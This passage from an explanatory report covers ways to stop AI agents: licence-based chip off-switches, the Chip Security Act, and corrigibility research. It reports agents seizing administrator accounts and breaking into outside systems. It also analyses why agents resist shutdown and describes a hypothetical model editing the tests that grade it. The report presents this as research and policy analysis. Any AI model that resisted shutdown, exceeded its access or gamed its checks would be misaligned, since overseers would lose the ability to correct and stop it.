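The check relies on a public-key signature. The authority has two mathematically linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may know. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the message, but cannot in practice use that key to sign anything. Petrie would put the public key in the chip's permanent wiring. An owner who took the chip apart would find no secret that could help to forge a licence, and could not reuse an old licence because it would not match the chip's current nonce.

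Each block also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. When its allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. Hackers usually need only one weakness, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 per block is barely enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. But blocks five times larger would still use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

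### One hour, one day or thirty days

The authority has to decide how much computing each licence allows. Suppose a data centre runs its chips at full speed and renews each licence when half its allowance is left.

| Length of licence | Longest a chip can run after a refusal | Longest outage at the authority that stops no chips | Requests per day from a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 48 million |
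| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 67,000 |

A chip cannot distinguish a refusal to renew its licence from a broken connection. With 24-hour licences, a refusal stops every chip within a day, but so does an outage that lasts longer than a day. Shorter licences stop chips sooner after a refusal but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

OpenAI staff discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. If the authority had refused to renew OpenAI's licences that day, one-day licences would have stopped the agents by July 6, well before they broke into Hugging Face. Thirty-day licences could have let them run until August 4. One-hour licences would have stopped them sooner, but an afternoon-long fault at the authority would halt every hospital and bank that relied on these chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with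 a backup of satellite links or hand-carried storage devices, which would usually arrive too late to renew a one-hour licence.

These times are approximate because the allowance counts operations rather than hours. A chip running at a tenth of full speed could make a 24-hour licence last ten days. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so even a chip with 29 days left would need a new licence after a brief power cut. Long licences would therefore offer little protection if a storm cut off both electricity and communications.

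A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes adjusting the speed continuously, with controls that the model cannot reach. Either would be less disruptive than a full stop, but at 1% an hour's work would take more than four days, which would still disrupt a hospital that relied on the chip.

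Petrie designed the switch mainly to prevent people from using large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips. A thief never receives a licence, so the switch suits that purpose. It is less suited to stopping a runaway agent, which usually runs on chips whose owner has a licence. The authority would first have to learn about the agent and then withhold permission from the right chips. In Petrie's main design, nonces are random and do not identify the chip, so a company that had lost its permission might send its requests through another company. An alternative version gives each block an identity number, which could make narrow stops easier to enforce.

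### What engineers can build now

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The main ones fall into four groups.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Export controls, inspections of data centres, cutting off a cloud customer |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Checking a chip's location with software, a register of chips |
| Plausible, but no working prototype | Off-switches, remote disabling, secure counters of a chip's operations |
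| Only a concept | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically |

Most existing measures operate outside the chip, but some components of an off-switch are already on sale. NVIDIA's H100 chip has counters that track its operations and keys that let it check whether its internal software is genuine. Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock. But the H100's protections were designed for customers who share computers in the cloud, and would not stop an owner who attacked the chip physically.

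Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level enforcement would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the switches would be common between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari warns that other countries may learn to make advanced chips in the meantime, which would weaken a rule that depends on a few manufacturers.

### The Chip Security Act

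A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. Some early coverage suggested that the bill would also keep smuggled chips from starting. Lilly, in *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, compared the plan to a wheel clamp.

The Act's sponsors have since made clear that they are not asking for an off-switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add the Act to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone had illegally diverted them. This could be periodic inspections, formal assurances from a trusted company, or a signal from the chip. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

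The text also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That goes too far, because declining to require kill switches doesn't ban them.

A trusted server can check how far away a chip is by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back. The chip must therefore be within 600 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may be busy.

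This is much cheaper than an off-switch. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that running the whole scheme would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra staff. Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

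The Chip Security Act's schedule is slow, though. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the deadline for the first requirements was originally 180 days and is now a year. Stronger requirements might not arrive for about four years. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random, because a company that expects a visit could hide the evidence.

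The Act now looks likely to become law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the defence bill includes it and that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

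Breaking the Chip Security Act's rules would violate existing export law, so Congress would not need to create a new offence. But verifying a chip's location does not shut the chip down, and chips running a runaway agent in a licensed data centre would pass every location check.

### What the chipmakers say

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said representatives of NVIDIA, an association member, told him privately that they could of course track the chips, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not comment, but it already offers data centres optional software that can show where their chips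 are (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

NVIDIA objects much more strongly to off-switches. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared them to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. The company cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also noted that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

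NVIDIA has a commercial reason to resist, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. Some of its objections don't apply well to Petrie's proposal, because the switch would not be secret and a legislature could limit it to data-centre chips, as the Chip Security Act does with location checks. But NVIDIA is right that a remote control creates a single point of failure, because whoever controls the private key would control all of the thousands of blocks that protect the chip in Petrie's design.

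### Who holds the keys

Anyone who stole the private key could license any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If five governments each held a key, the number of signatures required would determine how many of them could issue a licence together and how many could block one.

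| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that must refuse to halt the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one government halt every chip, and permanently losing one key would also halt them all. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise, because no country could stop the chips alone and they could still be licensed if two keys were lost. But three governments would then have to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous AI system, which could take longer than the licence lasts.

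If only the United States held the keys, other countries would depend on its goodwill. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, after an order aimed at foreign users, gave them a reason to worry. China was already suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over possible tracking in the H20, a chip approved for sale in China. A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) warned that an American agency might one day disable hardware from overseas. Countries that fear this could buy chips without a switch or develop their own. Ansari considers sovereignty a political problem that better engineering cannot solve, and reports that nobody has designed a shared authority in detail.

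An enemy could also use the switch for sabotage. It could attack the authority and so halt a whole country's AI data centres when their licences ran out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how to prevent a misaligned AI from shutting off other AI systems in this way. The concern is reasonable, given that OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts for themselves. The signing keys would have to stay on specialised hardware that no agent could reach.

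Petrie deliberately leaves open who should decide to refuse a licence. The proposal therefore answers only the first of Perez's four questions, which is what means exist. It does not specify who has authority, what evidence would justify a refusal, or whose knowledge should count.

### Tampering, old chips and small models

No chip is completely secure against an owner with enough time and equipment, but Ansari argues that, for companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than obeying. A government could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be hugely expensive. A government that secretly altered the design or the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip in a production run could then have the same weakness. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors look for evidence of cheating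 rather than making it impossible. Inspectors could also let the licences on a few chips lapse and check that those chips stop working.

Chips already sold would have no security blocks. Petrie has separately proposed a switch in firmware, the software built into a chip, which could arrive sooner but would be easier to defeat. Old chips' share of total computing power would shrink as new ones entered service. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide half the total after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But they could still run any model they can run today.

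Developers are also learning to do more with fewer chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. An off-switch in each chip would be more effective against such dispersed training than an order to close one data centre, because it would work wherever the chip was.

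An off-switch built into AI chips would not stop a harmful model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Legislators could require the switch in laptops and games consoles too, but then an outage at the authority controlling it would also shut those down.

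## Designing an AI agent that lets itself be switched off

Cancelled passwords, suspended accounts and chip-level switches stop an agent from outside, whatever its goal. Some researchers want to change the agent itself, so that it does not resist when somebody tells it to stop. They have found this hard to do without making the agent less useful.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose Larkfield tells its purchasing agent to keep machine parts in stock. The agent can't order parts once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other goal.

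"Want" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how an agent behaves. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that acts as though it wants to checkmate its opponent. Its operators can always switch it off, because it has no information about that possibility and no means of preventing it. An agent with an email account and access to other computers may have both the information and the means.

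Training may not remove the problem, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) shows that most of these goals can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to creates a new goal that fits the training equally well. With this new goal, an agent that gives enough weight to the future would avoid shutdown. If there are nine such states, at least nine in ten of the goals that fit the training would favour avoiding shutdown.

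Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats all the goals as equally likely, as if training taught an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would probably not steal an albino snake, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. An agent might also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respecting people's wishes. This is a good objection to the claim that most trained agents will resist shutdown, but developers still cannot assume that an agent will accept it. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven recent models together complied with more than 96% of requests in each of three settings.

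### The off-switch game

An agent might accept shutdown if it treated a person's decision to stop it as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

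Suppose Larkfield's agent is considering a large order of bearings. It estimates a 60% chance that the company needs them, which would make the order worth +10, and a 40% chance that the company is about to close the production line, which would make the order worth -10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Order at once | 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | No order | 0 |
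| Ask a manager who never makes mistakes | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The agent does best to ask the manager first, because the manager stops the order only if it would do harm. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent has this reason whenever the person always judges correctly and the agent is unsure whether its action will do good or harm.

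Real managers make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 - 10e. At an error rate of 10%, that is 5. At 40%, it is 2, the same as ordering at once. Above 40%, the agent does better by ordering without asking.

The agent's confidence matters just as much. In this example, asking the manager is better than acting without asking only while the manager is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

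| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Ordering at once | Asking a faultless manager | Error rate above which the agent bypasses the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain the order is good, whether or not it is right, expects to gain nothing by asking a person. Any chance that the person will answer wrongly gives it a reason not to ask.

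Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people err less often when more is at stake. In their formula, a person approves an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the manager misjudges an order worth 10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 45%. Asking about the bearings would then be worth 4.8.

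Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much doubt is also a problem, because a very uncertain agent would ask so often that it would be of little use.

Later work makes the result look more fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if people make mistakes, an agent has to be uncertain about what they want to keep its off-switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that a common training method can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say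 that they cannot compare the two. A manager torn between a cheap supplier and a fast one might choose differently on different days, and the agent could mistake this for error. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say when they cannot compare two options.

The manager and the agent may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either of them more information can make the agent wait for the manager more often or less often. A rule requiring agents to explain their plans would therefore not always make them more likely to wait, though it may be useful for other reasons.

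The most important assumption is that the agent's goal is to serve the person. If the goal of Larkfield's agent depends only on the number of bearings in the warehouse, the manager's opinion gives it no information about how to reach that goal.

### Corrigibility and indifference

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues proposed a broader aim called corrigibility, which does not assume that the agent's goal is right. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible agent:

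- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

Soares and colleagues considered adjusting the agent's goal so that it loses nothing by being shut down. For example, if the agent expects to earn 8 points by continuing and none after a shutdown, its designers could award it 8 points for shutting down. An award of 7 would give it a reason to prevent the shutdown, while an award of 9 would give it a reason to cause one, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody pressed the button.

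Even with exactly 8 points, the agent would only be indifferent. If a mouse chewed through the button's cable, the agent would have no reason to repair it, so it would not be corrigible. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best result Soares and colleagues could obtain. Their analysis assumes an agent that maximises a numerical score.

A simpler idea is to make shutdown the agent's goal and useful work the only way to reach it. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent would shut down immediately if it could, so the designers would have to block every shortcut to shutdown.

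In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on a narrower problem: an agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 10 points for fetching a crate from the yard and 6 for fetching one indoors. For safety, staff call it back from the yard half the time, and it then earns nothing. If the robot averages the points it actually earned, it values a trip to the yard at 5 points and starts to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

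A standard method called Q-learning avoids this. It values each step by the best thing the robot could do next, even if staff make the robot do something else, so the robot still values a trip to the yard at 10 points however often staff call it back. Orseau and Armstrong called such learners safely interruptible, and showed how to modify another common method, SARSA, to make it safely interruptible too. This holds only if the robot still completes enough trips to learn what each one is worth. It also covers only what the robot learns from past interruptions, so an agent that can plan ahead might still work out that disabling its off-switch would help it fetch more crates.

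### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Together, the theorems suggest that the qualities that make an agent useful also give it reasons to interfere with the button.

An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be switched off will try to get it pressed. This assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

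It is hard to build an agent that does not care when it shuts down. To show why, Thornley imagines an agent that looks for facts and can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, and Thornley proves that it can then be neutral about at most six of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it would prefer one shutdown time to the other. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it is neutral only between options that are exactly tied, so any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

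Patience makes the problem worse, because a more patient agent would give up more now to prevent a later shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. But an agent with no patience would be almost useless.

Thorstad replies that the theorems overlook what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could learn from a shutdown request that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would not want to ignore the request. This is a reasonable answer for agents whose training has mostly worked, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, which is the kind people are most likely to need to switch off.

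### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

Thornley's remedy is to give up complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates this with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint but don't create a preference between it and pistachio. Similarly, Thornley wants agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them is.

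Under a few further conditions, such an agent would not give anything up to change when it shuts down. Suppose Larkfield's agent is equally likely to have to stop at noon or in the evening. It could interfere to cut the chance of a noon stop to 10%, but it would then complete one fewer task whichever time it stopped.

| | Tasks done if it stops at noon | Tasks done if it stops in the evening | Chance of stopping at noon | Average |
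|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shutdown alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Interferes | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent would interfere, because 8.4 is more than 7. A neutral agent ignores how interfering changes the odds. It compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and does not interfere because not interfering gives the higher value in both comparisons. But if interfering didn't lower these values, the neutral agent would have no reason to avoid it.

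Thornley calls this a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The neutral agent would accept shutdown even if its only aim were to make paperclips. Neutrality may also be easier to train, because how long an agent ran is easier to measure than whether it manipulated someone.

Thorstad thinks neutral agents sacrifice too much performance. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by running for a short time or 1,000 by running for a long time. A neutral agent that chooses between them at random earns about 500 on average, half of what an ordinary agent would earn. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, but experiments have so far measured only how well they use the time they have.

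### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues would keep the agent's ordinary goal but rank the stop command above it. They first prove that the agent's preference about shutdown has to depend on the command. It should prefer to stop if a person has told it to, and to keep running otherwise.

A large bonus for obeying a shutdown command does not guarantee that an agent will obey. If obeying earns 100 points and each task earns 10, an agent with 11 tasks left could earn 110 by ignoring the command. The designers could raise the bonus, but a long enough list of tasks would still exceed it. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a good way of doing its work to a bad one.

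In the proposed solution, the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command. It compares how well they complete the task only if they are equal on obedience, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only if the first letters are the same. No number of completed tasks can therefore outweigh obeying a command to stop.

Absolute rules usually cause trouble under uncertainty. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any journey carries a small risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think that "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, as long as the surroundings can cope with a sudden stop. For example, an aircraft can lose its autopilot safely if it has a qualified pilot.

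The proof assumes that the value of obeying the command does not depend on the task. It also describes what the agent should prefer, but not how to train a neural network to prefer it. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn the rule from examples of human choices, and suggest building it in. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for large language models.

### What happened in training

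Researchers have tested Thornley's remedy more directly by training agents with a reward that shrinks each time an agent runs for the same length of time before shutdown in a series of attempts. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between short and long runs and instead learns to choose between them at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and four colleagues first made this work with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid.

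In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained more capable agents to handle grids they had not seen before. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents chose between early and delayed shutdown much more evenly than agents with ordinary training. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available in the time they had, depending on the training method. The researchers had not expected this improvement, and suspect that random choices stopped the agents from memorising the training grids.

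A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 questions with four possible answers: a good or bad short life and a good or bad long one. With training, Qwen's probability of choosing a long life fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

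A harder test used 500 questions of a kind the models had not seen in training. As in the example of the noon and evening stops, the models could choose to do worse at every shutdown time in return for a better chance of being shut down late.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
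| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly had an effect beyond the questions it used, but a 30% chance of interfering would be far too high for an agent in charge of anything dangerous. Llama also generalised too broadly and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when that would have improved its results at every shutdown time. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave in the middle of a long task.

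*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests another method, which trains an agent to plan as though it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent the request in advance. In a grid test of accepting shutdown, this method usually produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting and a hard-coded rule almost never did. In a second test, of accepting a new goal, large rewards worked about as well as this method. A language model also stopped trying to avoid shutdown when its instructions described the modified goal, though instructions are easier to change than trained behaviour.

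### What a law could require

A legislature could require companies to train their agents to accept shutdown and to test whether they do. It could not sensibly require a guarantee that agents will accept shutdown, because nobody yet knows how to verify one. As Thornley explains, if trainers penalise an agent for blocking its shutdown button, it may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised, or it may learn a general aversion to blocking the button that is too weak to hold when an unusually good opportunity arises. In either case, the agent could pass every test its trainers had thought of.

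Passing would still be useful evidence. If an agent accepts shutdown in 3,000 independent tests out of 3,000, an inspector can be about 95% confident that it would refuse no more than once in 1,000 similar cases. But at that rate, an agent that receives a million stop commands a year could refuse up to 1,000 of them. The tests would also provide little evidence about how the agent would behave in very different situations, including the rare emergencies in which stopping matters most.

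The test results could also go out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable, which is a poor assumption for agents that act and adapt on their own. If Larkfield gives its agent access to a new payment service, the agent may gain a new way to avoid shutdown. The law would therefore have to require new tests after significant changes.

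Making it a crime to release any agent that might resist being switched off would be unfair, because companies cannot rule out that risk. Skipping required tests, or releasing an agent that had failed them, would be much easier to define and prove as an offence.

A legal requirement could also help careful companies compete. If accepting shutdown makes an agent less useful, a company that trains its agents to accept it may lose customers to one that does not. The requirement would remove this disadvantage, at least among companies that have to follow it.

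Legislators would also have to decide whose stop command the agent must obey. The off-switch game has only one person, but the laboratory that hosts the model, Larkfield's manager and a government official might all give the agent different instructions. An engineer cannot give a stop command absolute priority until somebody has decided which of them may issue it and who may cancel it.

Until companies can verify that an agent will accept shutdown, people need ways to stop it that do not depend on its preferences. Such outside controls bring an agent closer to MuZero, which cannot interfere with its operators whatever it prefers. Resistance is rare in recorded incidents, but the controls are still useful because a cooperative agent may misunderstand a stop command or never receive it. They work only if the agent cannot reach the systems that control them.

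Better training could make outside controls more effective. Thornley's conditions do not rule out a neutral agent creating other agents to help with its work. But it would not go to extra effort to hide them to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of finding and stopping them too.

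## Evaluators inside the laboratories and limits on the pace of development

People can stop an agent only if someone notices in time that it needs stopping. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until July. The heads of several laboratories have since backed having outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could see such signs themselves. They have also backed slower development of more capable models, so that people have time to examine one before the next arrives.

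### From a staff letter to a plan for legislation

The call to slow down first came in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter asking for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Perez puts the total at 1,293 signatories by mid-September. Company leaders signed as well as other staff, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

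*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks this has made progress much faster since the summer. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

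Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could now use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this.

He proposed three steps:

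1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and the way it trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA disagreed and thought companies should get the engineering right rather than slow down, with independent evaluators checking their work. The warnings ran into "political intransigence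 in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

The second step may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down together. Several of these companies already face a lawsuit that accuses them of doing so. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a general rule that capability must not advance faster than safety. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

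### One model under the November plan

Suppose Congress enacts the outline, and a laboratory wants to start training a new model on March 1, 2028. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that the duty to assess risks would apply whenever a laboratory starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it. The laboratory therefore has to consider in February what the model might be able to do and how staff will contain it.

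In April, the embedded evaluators read the training logs and notice that the model has learned to edit the tests that grade its code. Outsiders who received only the finished version might have missed this, because the model could behave well while they examined it. The evaluators report the problem, and the laboratory repairs the tests.

Government testers or a licensed private firm then examine the model. They could block internal training as well as a release. This would be a significant new power, because neither the EU's AI Act nor H.R. 9917, the American kill-switch bill, clearly covers a model its developer has never released.

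Training ends on June 1. Before staff start using the model, the laboratory has to assess it again. If it is significantly more capable than earlier models, the speed limit also requires the laboratory to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, so the wait would end between July 31 and August 30. If the model has crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security, the law would block its deployment.

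Whether a laboratory must wait depends on what "significantly more capable" means. If the threshold were a 10% improvement on the previous model, a laboratory could build nine models in a row, each 5% better than the last, and never have to wait. The ninth would be about 55% better than the model the laboratory started with. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait. They would also need an agreed measure of capability. Amodei credits OpenAI with a possible one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

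### How much time a wait would buy

A wait matters more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build one model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next, to 90 days, then 45. Suppose also that work on the next model stops completely during each wait.

| Wait after each model | When the fifth model is ready | Time between the fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|
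| None | Day 349 | 11 days |
| 14 days | Day 405 | 25 days |
| 60 days | Day 589 | 71 days |
| 90 days | Day 709 | 101 days |

Real training runs could not keep shrinking like this, and a laboratory would keep working with its older models during a wait, so the delays would be shorter. But the example shows why Amodei wants a fixed minimum. With a 60-day wait, a laboratory could finish at most about six such models a year, however fast the work went.

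Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may still use a new model for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI took about two months to understand what the first signs of trouble there meant. If other laboratories are equally slow, 14 days would be too short, 60 would be barely enough, and 90 would leave a month to act. One incident is not enough to determine how long the wait should be, but it is a better basis than choosing a round number.

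Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. If a review takes 100 days and a new model arrives every 71, the reviewers fall 29 days further behind with each model. They call the unfinished checks "review debt". Each laboratory would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

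Requiring a completed review has an advantage over requiring a fixed wait, which ends even if the reviewers have found something they cannot explain. But a fixed wait is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check two dates rather than judge whether a review was good enough. A law could require both.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

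### What METR could not rule out

METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has already shown what outside evaluators can add. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic had published the risk report with parts removed, and METR saw examples that the public did not.

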